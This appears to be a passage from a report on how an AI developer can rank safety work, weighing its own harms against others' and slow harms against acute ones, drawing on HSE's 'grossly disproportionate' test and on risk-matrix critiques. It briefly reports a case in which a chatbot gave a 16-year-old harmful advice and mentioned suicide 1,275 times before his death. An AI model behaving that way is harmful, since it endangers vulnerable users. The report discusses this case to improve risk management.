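The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, expects employers to reduce risks unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a measure isn't worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". HSE has no fixed rule for setting the factor, but one of its divisions has a rule of thumb. It uses up to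 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, starting from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

If a company must spend up to $3 to avert $1 of harm from its own plant, but only up to $1 to avert $1 of harm from anyone else's, then w is 2. If the $3 were $2 or $10 instead, w would be 1 or 9. Ranking by weighted cost of delay gives the order A, D, B, C for all three values of w.

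The comparison is loose because HSE's factor depends on the size of the risk as well as on who is responsible, and neither HSE nor the courts designed it for choosing between a company's own harms and other people's. But it shows that a regulator can ask more of the party responsible for a risk without requiring unlimited spending. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that decisions about whether to take a precaution lean towards safety because the law presumes that this party should take it.

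### Own harms first, up to a minimum standard

A developer could also set a minimum standard for its own products, bring them up to it first, and then rank everything else by how much harm a delay would cause. This treats the duty not to harm people as strict until the products meet the standard, so the developer can't excuse the harm they cause by doing more good elsewhere. After that, harms of the same size count equally, whoever causes them.

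Engineers who manage risks in other industries already work in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method that sorts risks into those that nothing can justify, those that a company should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. Companies weigh costs against benefits only for the middle group. HSE likewise says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be used to undermine existing standards and good practice. Other established methods do allow offsetting. Under one called "globally at least equivalent", a company may accept a worse risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere.

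Suppose the minimum for A takes two engineers and the minimum for C takes one. With ten engineers, that leaves five for D and two for B. If harm averted is proportional to the number of engineers, and they finish the remaining work in two years, the total is $171 million. This is $14 million less than the highest possible total and about the same as the total from ranking by weighted cost of delay with w at 1. However, some work on dependence starts straight away.

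The rule fails if the developer sets the minimum too high or too low. A minimum of "no user ever becomes dependent" would occupy all ten engineers indefinitely, while "the agents have some monitoring" might be met in an afternoon without protecting anyone. The rule also gives too much weight to small shortfalls. A developer whose agents fell just below the minimum would have to finish that work before helping hospitals in far greater danger. The UN Guiding Principles would give a different order, since they rank the harms a company is involved in by severity, whatever its part in them.

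Restricting the agents until the monitor is ready would also meet the minimum, without using any engineers.

### Separate budgets for acute and accumulating risks

Another approach is to give acute risks one budget and accumulating harms another. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends setting aside enough staff and time for risk management before a model's release, because the work can be slow. Just finding ways to attack a system may take several experts hundreds of hours. Reserving a budget for accumulating harms applies the same idea, so that each new emergency doesn't pull staff away from them.

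Separate budgets for imminent and slow harms are a compromise that lets work start on both while people still disagree about whether there is a stronger moral reason to address imminent harms. They also hedge against errors in the estimates, since a team that greatly underestimates slow harms will still have some people working on them.

In the example, separate budgets don't change which projects go first. If one team works on acute risks and the other on accumulating harms, and each starts with the project that has the higher cost of delay, they choose B and D again, and C still waits. Putting the second team on C instead of D would reduce the total to $142 million. Separate budgets protect work on slow harms as a group, so a developer worried about one slow harm in particular has to reserve staff for it.

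The size of each budget is also arbitrary. Keeping the budgets fixed does obvious damage if the acute team has to turn away a project that would avert $60 million in harm while the other team works on one that would avert $2 million. A developer could allow transfers but limit them, for example to one engineer in five at each yearly review, because moving staff whenever the other budget looked better would in effect merge the two.

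### Dividing the work among several parties

Other organisations can work on these risks too. Suppose a government security agency also has a team free for a year. Working alone on B, the agency would avert $50 million of harm and the developer $60 million. Working alone on A, the developer would avert $40 million, but the agency would avert only $5 million because it doesn't know the developer's systems.

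The developer is better at both. Together they avert $90 million if the developer takes A and the agency takes B, but only $65 million if they swap. The developer has what economists call a comparative advantage in A, because for each dollar of harm it averts there, it gives up less in B than the agency would. A developer that cares only about results can therefore have good reason to start with harms from its own products, even if it gives no extra weight to having contributed to them.

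This depends on the agency doing its part. If the developer takes A and the agency spends the year on something else, they avert $40 million when the developer could have averted $60 million by itself. The developer should ask for a commitment before it leaves B to others. Commitments matter even more for D, because so many parties could each leave it to the others.

Comparative advantage also ignores fairness. The developer whose open-weight model the criminals use would do none of the work on B if the agency were better at it. One answer is to have the most suitable party do the work and those responsible help pay for it. Climate researchers have a tool for dividing such costs. The *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, built by the Stockholm Environment Institute and EcoEquity, combines each country's responsibility and capacity into one index and lets users choose the weight of each.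 It isn't presented as giving a single correct answer. One campaigners' map built on the same method weights the two equally and counts emissions since 1850, according to Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014).

Suppose patching hospitals' software costs $10 million, and one developer has 80% of the responsibility but 20% of the capacity to pay. It owes $5 million if responsibility and capacity count equally, and $6.5 million if responsibility gets three-quarters of the weight. People may still disagree about the weight, but stating it makes the disagreement clear. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' safety policies tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't say how to combine them.

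### Counting severity twice

Cost of delay is already an amount of harm, so multiplying it by severity counts severity twice. Suppose one project has a cost of delay of $20 million and addresses a risk with a severity score of 5. Another has a cost of delay of $30 million and addresses a risk with a severity score of 3. A team that multiplies the two numbers gets 100 and 90, and starts with the first project. Delaying the second project then costs $10 million more than delaying the first would have.

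Rankings often count irreversibility twice as well, because the UN's definition of severity includes it and it also makes delay more harmful. They can also count the developer's contribution twice. If the developer counts only its own fifth of the harm to workers and then multiplies by a weight based on that fifth, it reduces D twice for the same reason.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that if two factors are strongly correlated, the second adds little information. He suggests using statistics to find such factors, but a team with a dozen projects has too little data for that. Such a team can instead check, for each pair of columns, whether a change in one would usually change the other. If so, it should drop one column or redefine the two so that they no longer overlap.

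### Scores that look more exact than they are

Many teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, and multiply the scores. They often plot the results on a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists the matrix among its measures for general-purpose AI, and the EU's Code of Practice accepts risk scores and matrices as well as probability distributions.

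*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. They may give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is roughly true of many AI risks, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

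Krisper repeats an example from Cox that resembles the problem of slow harms. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The small spills would be rated a medium risk because each is negligible in severity, while the weekly spill would be rated a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly spill. A developer would make the same mistake if it rated each lonely evening a user spent with a chatbot as negligible.

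Scores from 1 to 5 are also only labels, as Curtis and Carey warned, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. According to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of the answers people give on a five-point scale are 3 or 4, so most scores are close together.

The scores in the Delphi study are also close together. Concentration of power averaged 3.47, just behind the three risks that tied for first. The panel gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the confidence interval (12.1% to 24.8%) overlaps those of all three. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the same level on their scale may not be equally severe for different kinds of harm. The top level includes both a million deaths and lasting authoritarian rule, which some people might consider as bad as 100 million deaths.

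*AI Harmonics* (2025) defends rankings in words or levels by arguing that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another without being able to say by how much, particularly if one is psychological and the other financial. This is a good reason to sort harms into levels, but not to multiply the levels together.

A team can use real units where it has them and give a low, middle and high estimate for each figure. If two projects' ranges overlap so much that either could rank higher, the team should treat them as tied. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as discrimination, it can set a minimum standard and leave them out of the sum. An estimate of "$5 million" for emotional dependence is no better than a rating of "moderate" if nobody can explain where the figure came from.

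### Slow harms at the end of every queue

C comes last when risks are ranked by how much would be lost by delay, with or without extra weight for contribution. In two years there will be new acute risks on the list, and C could easily come last again and keep being postponed.

Operating systems have the same problem. One that always runs the shortest job next may never get to a long one, so some raise a job's priority the longer it waits. A safety team could double the score of any project that it passes over at a six-monthly review. C's score would rise from 9 to 18, 36 and then 72 after 18 months, enough to outrank a new project with a score of 60. The doubling is arbitrary, but it limits how long C can wait. A trigger based on measured harm is better if the team can measure the harm. Otherwise, a fixed start date is better than nothing.

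Estimates for slow harms may also be too low from the start. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers test many of their controls on short interactions, although some of the most severe harms build up gradually. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The model had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats. A team that estimated C's figures from single conversations would miss such harm, so it should track the same users over months.

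### Developers judging their own share

The weighted rules give a developer a reason to understate its contribution. With w at 1, A ranks first only if the developer's share is above 0.92. If managers argue that a customer's vague instructions were a tenth of the cause of the break-ins, the share falls to 0.9 and D ranks first. If they argue it down to below 0.5, B also ranks above A.

Outside assessors can help, but only if they are independent. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. They list proposals to prevent this, including pooled or public funding, a regulator's list of assessors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Nobody has settled how to enforce such rules, and few organisations have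 the skills and computing power to carry out these assessments.

A developer can also guard against its own bias by using the top of the plausible range for its share of responsibility. This fits Barry's view that a party should act on a mere suspicion that it contributed substantially to a severe harm. The developer can also test the ranking by trying every share at both ends of its range. If the order stays the same, the exact figures don't need to be settled.

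A developer's share may start at zero and later rise. Barry and Øverland think a bystander who fails to help can become a contributor to the harm. If the developer ignored so many warnings about B that its share rose above one third, B would rank above A when w is 1.

### A procedure for one afternoon

Four or five people could do the following in about four hours. At least one of them should have no stake in any of the projects.

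1. List up to ten projects. Each should name a safeguard and take about the same effort as the others. Include at least one for a slow harm and one for a harm from the developer's own products.
2. Check every product against its minimum standard. If one falls short, assign people to fix it or restrict the product today.
3. Ask each person to estimate, alone, how much harm every project would avert if it started now and if it started at a stated later date. Collect a low, a middle and a high figure before anyone discusses them.
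4. Subtract the later figure from the earlier one to get the cost of delay. Divide by duration if some projects are much longer than others.
5. Ask the person with no stake to set the developer's share of each harm, again as a range.
6. Agree on w before looking at any results, then rank the projects by cost of delay × (1 + w × share).
7. Strike out any project that another party is better placed to do and has promised to do.
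8. Vary the inputs and note which changes would alter the projects that get staff now.
9. Give every slow harm on the list either some staff or a start date, and record the reasons for the whole order.

HSE says that a company ought to vary its assumptions especially when it is using the analysis to show that it need not do more. A developer should therefore test its figures hardest when the ranking lets it put off work on its own product. It should vary at least these inputs:

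- The extra weight w. Try 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.
- The developer's share. Use both ends of the range.
- The harm averted now and later. Start with the project whose effects are hardest to predict.
- The length of the delay. If most agents go on sale this spring, A might lose $20 million of its value in six months while D loses $2 million, because the unions' negotiations haven't begun. A would then go ahead of D whatever w was.
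- The number of projects that the developer will ever finish. If it will leave some undone, compare them by harm averted.

D is among the first two of the four illustrative projects for any value of w, so w only determines whether A or B joins it. The estimate for D matters more. If starting D now would avert $35 million instead of $70 million, its cost of delay would fall to $13 million, and the two teams should take A and B. D's estimate is also the least certain, because it depends on what unions and legislators do with the data. The developer could put one team on A straight away if it had set w above 0.5, or on B if it had set w lower. Before committing the second team, it could spend two weeks asking the unions whether they would use the data.
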